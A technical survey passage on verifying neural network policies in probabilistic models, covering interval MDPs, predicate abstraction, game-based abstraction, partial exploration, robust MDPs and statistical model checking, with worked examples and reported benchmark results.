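A box cannot record how features depend on each other, which is part of the difficulty. For example, if a car is between 0 and 10 metres along a road and another car is always exactly 5 metres ahead, the second car is between 5 and 15 metres along. A box stores only these two ranges, so it includes the case where the rear car is at 10 metres and the front car is at 5, which would mean they had collided. An octagon, a region that also limits the sums and differences of pairs of features, can record that the distance is exactly 5 metres and exclude this case.

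### Interval MDPs for stochastic networks

A network that picks its actions at random causes another problem, because its action probabilities can differ from one position in a region to the next. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use interval MDPs for such networks. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number:

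L(R, j, R′) ≤ probability of moving from R to R′ ≤ U(R, j, R′)

Here j is the part of region R that contains the true state. To find an upper bound on the probability of failure, the solver chooses the part j and the probabilities within the ranges that make failure most likely. The probabilities of each choice must add up to 1.

The ranges come from the network's scores. Bacci and Parker describe the region and the network as a mixed-integer linear program and compute the highest and lowest possible score of each action. An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and the other scores are as low as possible, and lowest in the opposite case. Suppose that in stage 2 the network chooses between a and b, and its scores over the region range from 2 to 3 for a and from 0 to 1 for b. The softmax function then gives

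highest probability of a = e³ / (e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.953

lowest probability of a = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.731

The range may be wider than necessary, since the highest score of a and the lowest score of b may occur at different positions.

In the worst case, the network picks a with probability 0.731 and b with probability 0.269, so it gets through stage 2 with probability 0.731 × 0.95 + 0.269 × 0.8 ≈ 0.910. If it always picks a in stage 1, it reaches the goal with probability at least 0.864. With only the action set {a, b} and no action probabilities, the lower bound would be 0.76. The interval MDP thus keeps much of the information that action sets lose for softmax networks.

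If the ranges are too wide, the program splits the region until no action's probability can vary by more than a chosen amount φ within any piece. Solving the integer programs takes time, so the program first samples 1,000 positions. If an action's sampled probabilities differ by more than φ, it splits the region without solving the integer programs. Otherwise, it solves them to compute the guaranteed range. It also uses the samples to decide where to cut, by finding the line that best separates positions with high and low action probabilities.

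One of the test tasks was cruise control. A car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and a network chooses whether the rear car accelerates or brakes. The cars start 3 to 10 metres apart, and the rear car's initial speed is between 26 and 32 metres per second. The table gives upper bounds on the probability that the rear car overtakes the front one, meaning they collide, within seven steps. "Reuse" means that when a new region lies inside one the program has already explored, the program uses the old region instead of exploring the new one.

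| Region shape | φ | Reuse | Upper bound on collision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Boxes | 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 64 |
| Boxes | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Boxes | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Other polyhedra | 0.33 | yes | 0.47 | 70 |
| Other polyhedra | 0.33 | no | 0.038 | 113 |

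All these bounds are valid, so the collision probability is at most 0.031. The bound of 0.62 is twenty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from using coarse regions. A high upper bound is therefore poor evidence that a network is dangerous.

With the same settings, the bounds were lower for octagons than for boxes, and often took less time to compute, because octagons needed fewer regions. Bacci and Parker chose the sides of the other polyhedra to follow the network's decision boundaries, but this did not help. They attribute this to the shapes grouping together large areas that eventually overlapped with the unsafe states.

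In a second task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. For a large range of starting heights and speeds, boxes with reuse gave an upper bound of 0.63 after 30 minutes, while octagons with reuse proved after 33 minutes that the ball never stops within the 20 steps. For the pendulum, which now had three possible actions, the program reached six steps and gave an upper bound of 0.057. All these experiments had a three-hour time limit, and building the interval MDP took most of the running time.

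The solver can also choose the worst part of each region but the lowest failure probability within the ranges. Bacci and Parker warn that the result is not necessarily a lower bound on the failure probability, because the real state may be in a safer part of the region than the one the solver chose.

### Predicates and counterexamples

A lower bound requires evidence that a real run can fail. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) obtains this evidence by checking whether failures in the region model can really happen, and it also removes the step limit. The features are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the states are finite in number but too many to list. The network always picks the same action in a given state, but the action's outcome may depend on chance and on choices that the model leaves open.

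Policy predicate abstraction defines regions by predicates, conditions such as x + y ≤ 1 that are true or false in each state. States with the same truth values for all predicates form one region, so m predicates give at most 2^m regions. To decide whether a transition belongs in the model, the program uses a solver to check whether the starting region contains a state in which the network picks the transition's action and the outcomes land in the given regions.

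The method begins with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others. It then refines the regions until it can decide whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold:

1. Compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe region. This abstract maximum is an upper bound on the real probability.
2. If it does not exceed the threshold, report that the policy is safe and stop.
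3. Otherwise, collect paths to unsafe regions, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the threshold.
4. Check whether the real system, controlled by the network, can follow all these paths from the same initial state.
5. If it can, report that the policy is unsafe. The total probability of the paths is a lower bound on the real probability.
6. If the check fails, add predicates that separate the states that the model confused, and return to step 1.

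This method is called counterexample-guided refinement. The collected paths are a counterexample to the claim that the policy is safe, and the method splits regions only where a counterexample turns out to be false.

Suppose the threshold for the crash probability in the corridor is 0.1, and all four cells of stage 2 form one region. The abstract maximum is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. The most probable path to a crash goes through stage 2 with action b and has probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, which exceeds the threshold on its own. The robot could physically take b where it enters stage 2, but the network picks a there. The abstract model allows b only because the network picks it in cell 4, which belongs to the same region. The program adds the predicate "at most 3 metres from the left wall", which separates cell 4 from the other three cells. The abstract maximum then falls to 0.05 + 0.95 ×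 0.05 = 0.0975, which is below the threshold, so the policy is safe.

With a threshold of 0.09, the same regions would give the opposite verdict. The robot can crash in stage 1 with probability 0.05 or in stage 2 with probability 0.0475. Both paths are real, and their total probability of 0.0975 exceeds the threshold. The total also equals the abstract maximum, so the lower and upper bounds are equal.

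Each path may be possible from some initial state even though no single initial state allows all of them. Suppose a gust blows a robot into room L or room R, each with probability 0.5. In room L it crashes only if it started on the left, and in room R only if it started on the right. The crash probability is 0.5 from either side, but adding up the two paths gives 1. The program has to detect this and split the initial region. It checks the paths against the environment first and includes the network only if they pass, because queries about the network take more computation.

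Each refinement separates at least two states that previously shared a region. Since there are finitely many states, the method eventually reaches a verdict, although this can take far too long in practice. To obtain an interval instead of a verdict, Vinzent and colleagues run the loop with different thresholds, keeping the predicates from one run to the next. They stop when the lower and upper bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

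#### What the experiments achieved

The tests used three planning tasks. In Blocksworld, blocks may drop onto a table, and the state is unsafe if too many lie there. In Puzzle, a sliding tile may end up in an unsafe position. In Transport, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some networks accounted for move costs, and some chose only from the available actions.

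Each of the 32 instances had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The method finished 16 of them. The table shows a selection, with all bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the worst initial state:

| Task | Neurons per layer | Interval | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, with move costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 |
| 4 blocks, without move costs | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
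| 6 blocks, without move costs | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks, without move costs | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 |
| 4 blocks, with move costs, only available actions | 16 | 0.34 to 0.42 | limit reached |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached |

In ten of the 16 finished instances, the interval was 0.95 to 1 or 0.99 to 1. These narrow intervals show that the networks are very unsafe, but they provide little evidence of how well the regions limit the failure probability. An upper bound of 1 is always true, so the program only had to find enough real paths to an unsafe state. The other six instances, all Blocksworld tasks with four or six blocks, are stronger evidence for the method because the program also had to rule out most of the apparent failures.

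The bounds from an unfinished instance can still be useful. The interval of 0.34 to 0.42 is enough to approve a network if the limit is 0.5, or to reject it if the limit is 0.3. But 10 of the 16 unfinished instances, including all four Transport instances, ended with an interval of 0.1 to 1, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly safe network from one that always fails.

Checking the counterexamples often took most of the time. In eight instances, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths because each had only a small probability. Networks that chose only from the available actions were particularly difficult, and nine of those 13 instances reached the limit. This restriction makes training easier, but it complicates the regions where the network picks each action.

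Testing one threshold directly can be faster than computing an interval. For the instance with bounds of 0.27 and 0.28, confirming that the probability was at most 0.5 took 399 seconds when tested directly and 1,145 seconds during the gradual search for an interval. But for another instance, only the gradual search confirmed the threshold of 0.5 within the limits, presumably because the predicates from earlier thresholds helped.

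Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. They encoded each network in the model as an additional component that calculates every neuron's value. All the model checkers ran out of time or memory on every instance, except that Storm solved one with six blocks in 180 seconds, which the region method solved in under 80 seconds. Some of the model checkers do not support real-valued variables, so Vinzent and colleagues used rounded versions of the networks, which might not always pick the same action as the originals. The failures show that this way of encoding a network is impractical, but they are not evidence against COOL-MC, which was not in the comparison and queries the network from outside the model.

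### Keeping real choices apart from unknown positions

A region model can also contain real choices, for example when a faulty sensor leaves several actions possible in the same state. An ordinary MDP treats these choices and the unknown position within a region alike. Its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum, and its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. It gives no useful upper bound on the true minimum or lower bound on the true maximum, so a wide interval could be due to the faulty sensor or to coarse regions.

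Suppose the robot always picks a in stage 1, and stage 2 is a single region with two positions. At the left position, the faulty sensor allows {a, b}, and at the right position it allows {b, c}. The probabilities of reaching the goal are:

| Position in stage 2 | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Left, {a, b} | 0.76 | 0.9025 |
| Right, {b, c} | 0.475 | 0.76 |
| All choices merged | 0.475 | 0.9025 |

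If the position is unknown, the true worst case lies between 0.475 and 0.76, and the true best case between 0.76 and 0.9025. With a requirement of 0.8, the robot fails the worst-case test at either position, so a finer model would not help. The merged interval of 0.475 to 0.9025 does not show this. With a requirement of 0.7, whether the robot passes depends on the position, so splitting the region is worthwhile.

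Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the two kinds of choice apart by turning the region model into a game. At each step, one player picks a position in the region, and the other picks one of the actions available there. The game has four values, which enclose the true minimum and maximum separately:

both players minimise ≤ true minimum ≤ position player maximises, action player minimises

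position player minimises, action player maximises ≤ true maximum ≤ both players maximise

In the corridor, these four values are 0.475, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.9025. When only the position is unknown and the real system has no choices left, the true minimum and maximum are the same number. A merged model can then bound that number from both sides if it treats partly unsafe regions correctly for each bound.

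In an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the true minimum and maximum probabilities are 0.789 and 0.947. The game gives bounds of 0.7 to 0.889 for the minimum and 0.889 to 1 for the maximum, while merging all the choices shows only that both lie between 0.7 and 1. The difference can be even greater. If the true minimum is close to 0 and the true maximum is close to 1, a game may bound both tightly, but a merged model can give only the interval from 0 to 1, which contains every probability.

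One test of the method used Zeroconf, a protocol with which devices choose their own network addresses. For a network with eight existing devices and 64 addresses, grouping reduced the model from 838,905 states to 881. The minimal expected time for a new device to finish the protocol was 8.145 seconds, and the game gave bounds of 8.109 and 8.219. The maximal expected time was 8.225 seconds, with bounds of 8.123 and 8.305. Most of the detail in the original model therefore had little effect on these times.

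*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) proves that splitting regions never loosens any of the four bounds, and uses the distance between the bounds to decide which regions to split. Its program builds the full MDP before grouping the states, so it cannot be used if the full MDP does not fit in memory. *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction in PRISM* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) had already addressed this problem by forming the regions from the model's description instead.

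Applying game-based abstraction to neural networks requires finding the network's actions in each region without listing the region's states. Vinzent and colleagues tried Storm's own refinement method, which uses a variant of this abstraction, on the encoded networks, and it solved none of them. They can find the actions in a region with solver queries, but they get their lower bounds from real paths instead of a game.

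## How large a model can be, and what to do beyond that size

If a computer can list a model's states one by one, they don't need to be grouped into regions. Whether it can depends on the memory needed to store the states and the transitions between them, and on the time needed to query the network and compute the numerical solution.

### How quickly a model grows

Each added feature multiplies the number of states by up to the number of values it can take. In the collision avoidance task from the COOL-MC paper, an agent on a grid has to avoid two moving obstacles. Every object has two coordinates, so on a 10 by 10 grid each object multiplies the number of states by 100:

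| Objects on the grid | Coordinates | States |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2 | 100 |
| Agent and one obstacle | 4 | 10,000 |
| Agent and two obstacles | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent and three obstacles | 8 | 100,000,000 |

The number of actions can multiply too. In the bridge study, Gross gives each bridge ten condition levels and four possible measures, so adding a fourth bridge would multiply the number of states by up to ten and the number of joint actions in each state by four. The 50.9 million transitions could then grow to about two billion, even if no action had more possible outcomes than before.

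In 2022, Gross and colleagues measured how far COOL-MC could follow this growth on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Grid | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, one policy | Transitions, one policy | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 1,077,628 | 118.6 million | 1,000,000 | 29.3 million | 3,106 | 226 |
| 11 by 11 | 1,885,813 | 212.0 million | 1,771,561 | 52.4 million | 3,909 | 314 |
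| 12 by 12 | 3,148,444 | 359.8 million | 2,985,984 | 89.2 million | 6,619 | failed |

Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP of even the smallest grid. Fixing the policy hardly reduces the number of states, presumably because the obstacles move over the whole grid whatever the agent does. But it leaves only one of the four actions in each state, which cuts the number of transitions to about a quarter. This was enough to solve the two smaller grids. For the 12 by 12 grid, COOL-MC took almost two hours to build the chain, and then the check failed.

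These tests measured the expected number of steps until a collision, which Storm computes with its T=? operator. The agent lasted 471 steps on average on the smallest grid and 546 on the next. The network had trained on a much smaller grid without slippery ground, so these results are better evidence of how large a model the method can handle than of the network's skill. Gross uses the same operator in a 2026 study of platelet orders at blood banks to find how soon a network first places an order of a certain size.

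Adding memory increases the feasible grid size only slowly, because the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's side. A machine with 64 GB, eight times as much memory, could handle a grid of about 15 by 15. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 by 10 grid would still require far more memory than that.

The induced MDP of a permissive policy is between the chain and the full MDP in size. If each state on the 10 by 10 grid allows two actions on average, the model has about 59 million transitions, slightly more than the largest chain the laptop could check. With three actions it has about 88 million, nearly as many as the chain it failed to check. Allowing more actions per state therefore uses more memory, as well as making the bounds less informative.

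They also require more queries. Building the chain for the 10 by 10 grid took about 3 milliseconds per state, including one query. If the reading of every coordinate may be off by one, forming a single action set takes 3^6 = 729 queries, and at the same speed the whole model would take 26 days. Most of these queries are repeats, however, because a false reading in one state is usually the true reading in another. There are at most 12^6 (about three million) different readings, so a program that stores the network's outputs could finish in a few hours.

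Each round of value iteration goes through every transition once, and the number of rounds depends mostly on how long runs last. A property limited to 15 steps needs only 15 rounds, but one without a step limit can need many thousands.

### Exploring only the states that matter

Some methods give sound bounds without building the whole model, so they are the best ones to try next. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, adapted a planning algorithm called bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP) for this purpose. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every action in every state, which start at 0 and 1 unless the answer is already certain. To find the maximal probability of a crash, the program proceeds as follows:

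1. Simulate a run from the initial state. In each state, take the allowed action with the highest upper bound, and break ties at random.
2. When the run ends, go back along it and recompute the bounds of each action taken, as averages of the bounds of the possible next states.
3. Stop if the two bounds at the initial state are close enough. Otherwise, simulate another run.

The lower bound of a state is the highest lower bound among its actions, and its upper bound is the highest upper bound. For the corridor with {a, b} in both stages, three runs can be enough:

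| Run | Actions | Bounds after the run | Crash probability from stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, then b | b in stage 2: 0.2; a in stage 1: 0.24 to 1 | 0.24 to 1 |
| 2 | b, then a | a in stage 2: 0.05; b in stage 1: 0.36 | 0.36 to 1 |
| 3 | a, then b | a in stage 1: 0.24 | exactly 0.36 |

The method saves work when parts of the model barely affect the answer. Suppose that action a in stage 1 has a 0.001 probability of taking the robot into a warehouse with a million states instead of into stage 2. Even if the robot always crashed there, the crash probability after a would be at most 0.05 + 0.949 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.2408. This is less than the 0.36 for action b, so the program can report a worst case of exactly 0.36 without exploring the warehouse. If b has this 0.001 probability instead of a, the program can still place the worst case between 0.3598 and 0.3608 without exploring the warehouse,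 which is close enough for most purposes.

The bounds are sound whenever the program stops, because it allows an unexplored state any value from 0 to 1. As with interval iteration, end components can keep the upper bound at 1, so the program searches the visited states for them and merges each one into a single state.

Brázdil and colleagues compared BRTDP with PRISM on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The table shows the largest version of each model:

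| Model | States | PRISM, whole model (s) | BRTDP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 3.89 |
| Wireless network protocol | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.43 |
| FireWire protocol | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 7.90 |
| "mer" benchmark | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 2.41 |

BRTDP visited about a thousandth of the states on average. The table also shows that PRISM could solve models with far more states than COOL-MC's grids, although it ran on a computer with four times the memory and had no network to query. Building a chain of 26.6 million states would take 16 hours at the 2.2 milliseconds per state that COOL-MC needed on the larger grids.

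Rare events can slow the method down because simulated runs seldom reach them. This matters for safety checks, which often concern rare failures. When the program chose each next state by its true probability, the "mer" benchmark took 10.9 seconds in one version and 67.3 seconds in another, where some important states were unlikely. When the program instead always moved to the next state with the widest gap between its bounds, both versions took less than 3 seconds.

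None of these tests involved a neural network, but the combination is promising because the program needs a state's action set only when a run visits that state. Visiting a thousandth of the states would therefore also save nearly all the queries. Collision avoidance would probably benefit less than the protocols, since its runs last for hundreds of steps and spread over the whole grid. A step limit also enlarges the model, because the algorithm has to record the number of steps taken as part of the state. A limit of 100 steps turns a million states into 101 million, although the program may need to explore only a small part of them.

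*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) corrects errors in the earlier paper and allows more ways of choosing which states to update. It also explains that the method cannot use sound value iteration, which has to update all states together, or optimistic value iteration, which has no upper bounds to guide the search until it guesses them near the end.

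The Partial Exploration Tool (PET) was built for this kind of search. Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024), in *Playing Games with your PET*, extended it to games between two opposing players, a model that can also arise when states are grouped into regions. They report that PET was the most efficient partial-exploration tool in their tests.

### Dropping unlikely branches

A simpler approach is to cut off unlikely branches while building the model and keep track of how much probability they had. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, do this for networks that write sequences, such as the steps for manufacturing a part. At each point, their program cuts every continuation with a probability below 0.5 percent, and it abandons a sequence once its total probability falls below one in 10,000. If P_cut is the probability that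 a run enters a branch the program has cut off, then

computed probability ≤ true probability ≤ computed probability + P_cut.

For an unsafe event, only the upper end of the interval is a guarantee. Spieker and colleagues warn that a computed violation probability of zero does not rule out violations, because violations may occur in branches the program dropped. If the interval is too wide, the program restores the branches with the greatest impact. Impact is the probability of reaching a state multiplied by the probability cut off there.

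How much this saves depends on how confident the network is. The chains averaged 934 states for a manufacturing network trained on 1 percent of the data, but only 16 for one trained on 10 percent, because the latter put nearly all the probability on a single sequence. PRISM checked all 37,554 chains in the study without a failure.

These models are Markov chains, in which P_cut is a single number. In an induced MDP, P_cut depends on the policy, but the user can still bound the worst case by computing the maximal crash probability twice, counting every dropped branch as a crash for the upper bound and as safe for the lower bound. The program may drop only random outcomes, not actions, because an action in an action set has no probability to add to the bound.

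Pruning works best for short runs, because the dropped probability adds up with every step. Spieker and colleagues limit their sequences to 20 tokens.

### Simulating one network

When no method can produce sound bounds, simulation can still estimate the value of a single network. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) connects the network to modes, a program that simulates runs of the MDP and queries the network at each step. The program's memory use does not grow with the size of the model. In the paper's tests, the estimate had less than a 5 percent chance of being off by more than 0.01.

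The Okamoto bound, one of the formulas that modes offers, gives a sufficient number of runs n for a margin of error ε and an error probability δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs, regardless of how many states the model has. For ε = 0.001, it is 1.84 million. A margin of 0.01 is therefore feasible but of little use for confirming that a network fails less than once in a thousand runs. Ordinary test runs have the same problem.

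Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, in which a car has to reach a finish line on a grid without hitting a wall. The car can change its speed by one unit in each direction at every step, and each change fails with probability 0.2. They increased the model to almost 150 million states by dividing the track into smaller and smaller squares. The time for each starting square grew only linearly with the size of the map, and the number of runs hardly grew. Each query took 1 to 4 milliseconds.

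Simulation estimates the value of one starting state at a time, whereas solving the equations of a Markov chain gives the values of all its states at once. Because Gros and colleagues examined every square of every map, their scaling study took 158,377 hours of processing time, spread over several machines. The number of runs needed also depended on how well the network drove. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always finished needed few runs, and those in between needed the most.

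Estimates for every square can reveal problems that are not visible in the training reward. On one track, 20,000 more training episodes slightly increased the reward, but the probability of finishing from an area near the start dropped below 0.25.

### Sampling policies

Deep statistical model checking requires every action of the network to be known. If an action set contains several actions, many simulation programs pick one uniformly at random. For the corridor with {a, b} in both stages, this gives a success probability of about 0.766 and does not show that the worst case is 0.64.

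Scheduler sampling (a scheduler is another name for a policy) simulates many compliant policies and reports the most extreme values it finds. A table of the action in every state would take too much memory, so D'Argenio and colleagues represent each policy by a 32-bit number. Whenever the simulation reaches a state with several allowed actions, a hash function turns this number and the state into a new number that determines the action. The same policy number always gives the same action in the same state. Because it needs no table, the method can handle models with billions of states.

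The worst case found in a random sample of policies may be milder than the true one. Suppose a corridor has ten stages, and the robot falls down a shaft only if it picks b in all ten. Of the policies that always make the same choice in the same stage, one in 1,024 does this. A random sample of 100 such policies has a 91 percent chance of missing it, and the user then sees a worst-case risk of 0 when the true one is 1. More samples help, but 32-bit numbers can represent only about 4.3 billion policies, and many models have far more.

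Scheduler sampling can therefore show, with statistical confidence, that a worst case is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that guaranteeing acceptability would require knowing how likely the sample is to include an optimal policy, which is essentially as hard to determine as the original problem is to solve.

Testing more policies also requires more runs of each, because at least one estimate is more likely to be wrong by chance. To be 95 percent confident in all the estimates for 1,000 policies, the user can allow each estimate an error probability of 0.05 / 1,000. By the Okamoto bound, each policy needs about 53,000 runs for a margin of error of 0.01, so all 1,000 policies need about 53 million.

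### Checking single decisions

Neural network verifiers avoid the problem of large models by leaving out the environment. The computation they need depends on the network and the region of inputs they check, not on the number of states. Marzari and colleagues call such checks of single decisions the most mature kind of verification for reinforcement learning, and say that most methods that scale well build on it.

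Exact answers can still take a long time to compute. In one comparison from the survey, finding every input for which an aircraft collision avoidance network made an unsafe choice took 6,352 seconds. A method that found about 91 percent of these inputs took 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic method with similar coverage and a small error took 0.3 seconds.

Checking decisions one at a time does not show how risks add up over a run. In a corridor of 20 stages, a verifier might prove that the network picks the safest available action, a, in every stage despite any permitted sensor noise. The network then passes every check, but action a succeeds with probability 0.95 per stage, so the network reaches the goal with probability 0.95^20 = 0.358 and crashes in almost two thirds of runs. Detecting this risk requires a model of the environment, and Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main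 obstacle for methods that analyse whole runs. These methods also lack standard benchmarks, so it is hard to compare the model sizes that different tools can handle.

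## Checking what a reported bound covers

A reader usually cannot repeat the calculation of a reported bound, but can check the assumptions behind it. These are that the transition probabilities are right, that the deployed system acts as the verified network did, and that the property describes the failures that matter.

### Errors in the model

The PRISM file sets the success probability of action a to 0.95, so the always-a network has an exact value of 0.9025. If a really succeeds with probability 0.90, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.81. Storm's calculation is correct for the model in the file, so a more precise method would also return 0.9025. The error grows with longer runs. In a corridor of 20 stages, the value computed from the file is 0.358, while the true value is 0.122.

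Operating records can reveal such an error. If the robot has used action a 1,000 times, the file's probability implies about 950 successes, and a count of 900 would all but rule that probability out. Twenty uses are too few, since 18 successes fit both probabilities. A single occurrence of an outcome missing from the file, such as a flat battery in stage 1, shows that the model is incomplete.

Before there are any records, the user can calculate how large an error in the file's probability would still leave the requirement met. If the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.85, action a must succeed with probability at least √0.85 ≈ 0.922. The approval therefore still holds if the true probability is up to 0.028 lower than the one in the file.

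#### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A robust MDP builds such errors into the model. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe how it replaces the exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, from which an imagined opponent, called nature, picks the worst. For a fixed network π, the worst-case probability of reaching the goal solves

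x(s) = min Σ P(s′) · x(s′), over all distributions P that the model allows for action π(s) in state s

If a succeeds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the always-a network reaches the goal with probability between 0.81 and 0.9025.

When an action has more than two outcomes, the solver finds the worst distribution by giving every outcome its lowest probability and then assigning the remainder, starting with the worst outcome. Suppose an action leads to a crash (value 0) with probability 0.01 to 0.08, back to stage 1 (value 0.8) with 0.02 to 0.10, and to the goal (value 1) with 0.85 to 0.97. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.88, which leaves 0.12. The solver adds 0.07 to the crash, which brings it to its limit of 0.08, and adds the other 0.05 to the return to stage 1, which brings it to 0.07. The worst-case value is 0.08 · 0 + 0.07 · 0.8 + 0.85 · 1 = 0.906.

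The ranges can be estimated from data. After n trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with an error probability of δ. It has the same form as the Okamoto bound for simulation runs. With 950 successes in 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so a succeeds with probability at least 0.907 and the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.823. This guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence rather than certainty because the trials may have been unusually lucky. PRISM and Storm both support models with a range for each transition.

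Probability ranges do not account for an outcome that is missing from the model file. In the usual definition, a transition either has a positive lower limit on its probability or does not exist, so if the file omits a flat battery, the probability of that outcome stays at 0.

#### Worst-case probabilities and worst-case actions

The worst case over nature differs from the worst case over action sets. In the table, action a succeeds with probability 0.90 to 0.95 and action b with probability 0.75 to 0.80 wherever the probabilities are uncertain. Otherwise they are the usual 0.95 and 0.80.

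| What is uncertain | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the network always picks a | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| The probabilities | 0.81 | 0.9025 |
| The action, {a, b} in both stages | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| Both | 0.5625 | 0.9025 |

More trials can narrow the gap in the second row if the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, but they cannot narrow the gap in the third.

A "robust value" may not account for the worst action a network could choose. Research on robust MDPs is mostly about finding the best policy against the worst probabilities, so the standard formula takes the maximum over actions and the minimum only over probabilities. With the action set {a, b} in both stages, this formula gives 0.81 because a is always the better action, but a network that may pick b is guaranteed only 0.5625. The user therefore needs to know whether the calculation took the minimum over actions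 as well as probabilities.

The fast methods for robust MDPs ignore links between choices, which makes the computed worst case too pessimistic, as with action sets. Suppose extra weight helps the robot in stage 1 as much as it hurts it in stage 2, so that the two success probabilities always add up to 1.85. The true worst case is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, but treating the ranges as independent gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Computing the worst case with such links is NP-hard in general.

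*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind, which is not adversarial. The paper also shows that two policies with the same worst case can differ in quality. In its example of this, one action leads to a rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and another leads there with probability 2ξ. Both are worthless if ξ is 0, so their worst cases are equal, but the second is better for every other value of ξ. Equal worst-case bounds therefore do not show that two networks are equally good.

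### The verified network and the deployed one

Two programs can run the same trained weights and choose different actions. Suppose the network's scores in stage 2 are 0.8124 for a and 0.8121 for b. If the deployed hardware keeps three decimals, both scores become 0.812, and a program that breaks ties in favour of the last action picks b. The probability of reaching the goal then falls from 0.9025 to 0.76.

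The network's inputs can also differ between the analysis and actual use. In the sepsis study, each of the 716 patient conditions is a cluster of similar cases, and the network receives the cluster's average measurements. A real patient's measurements would differ from this average, so the network might choose another treatment. The computed survival probability therefore applies to a system that assigns the patient to a cluster and gives the network the cluster's averages. To cover a system that gives the network the patient's own measurements, each action set would have to include every treatment the network picks for any measurements in the cluster.

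The bridge network has an input called init_done, used only to help the model draw a random starting state. A deployed system has no such step but must still supply a value. Gross and colleagues ranked the inputs by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each, averaged over 22,394 states, and init_done came last. This suggests that its value matters little, but the input is presumably a flag that switches between two values, and the response to a small change is weak evidence of the response to a full switch. Rebuilding the chain with the wrong value, as the study did with a false year, would show whether the value matters.

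To find a mismatch, the user can log each state and the action taken, then compare that action with the one in the verified chain. If the network always picks the same action in a given state, a single difference is enough to show a mismatch. The best way to prevent mismatches is to build the chain by querying the deployed program itself, including its input processing, its tie-breaking and its rule for unavailable actions. The user has to rebuild the chain after any update to the program.

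### Networks with memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Its action depends on both the hidden state and the current observation, so it can act differently in the same environment state. Building the chain with one query per environment state therefore gives the value of a different policy from the network's.

Suppose that in stage 2 action a now leaves the robot in place with probability 0.5, takes it to the goal with probability 0.475 and crashes it with probability 0.025. A recurrent network tries a once and, if the robot has not moved, switches to c, which succeeds with probability 0.5. A single query with an empty memory returns a, so the chain repeats a until the robot moves, which gives a probability of 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95 of reaching the goal from stage 2. The network's real probability of reaching it is 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.5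 = 0.725.

In a log, this appears as two different actions in the same state. Adding the relevant history to the state, as Gross suggests, takes only one extra variable here, which records whether the policy has already tried a. Adding a whole hidden state is rarely practical, since even 12 numbers rounded to ten levels each have 10^12 combinations. The alternative is to allow both actions. Compliant policies may use memory, so the set {a, c} in stage 2 gives valid bounds of 0.5 and 0.95 from that stage. However, it is difficult to find every action that some possible history could cause.

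#### Verifying all runs

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify recurrent networks directly. They write properties in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" but no probabilities. The environment may have several possible next states, and a property counts as true only if it holds on every possible run.

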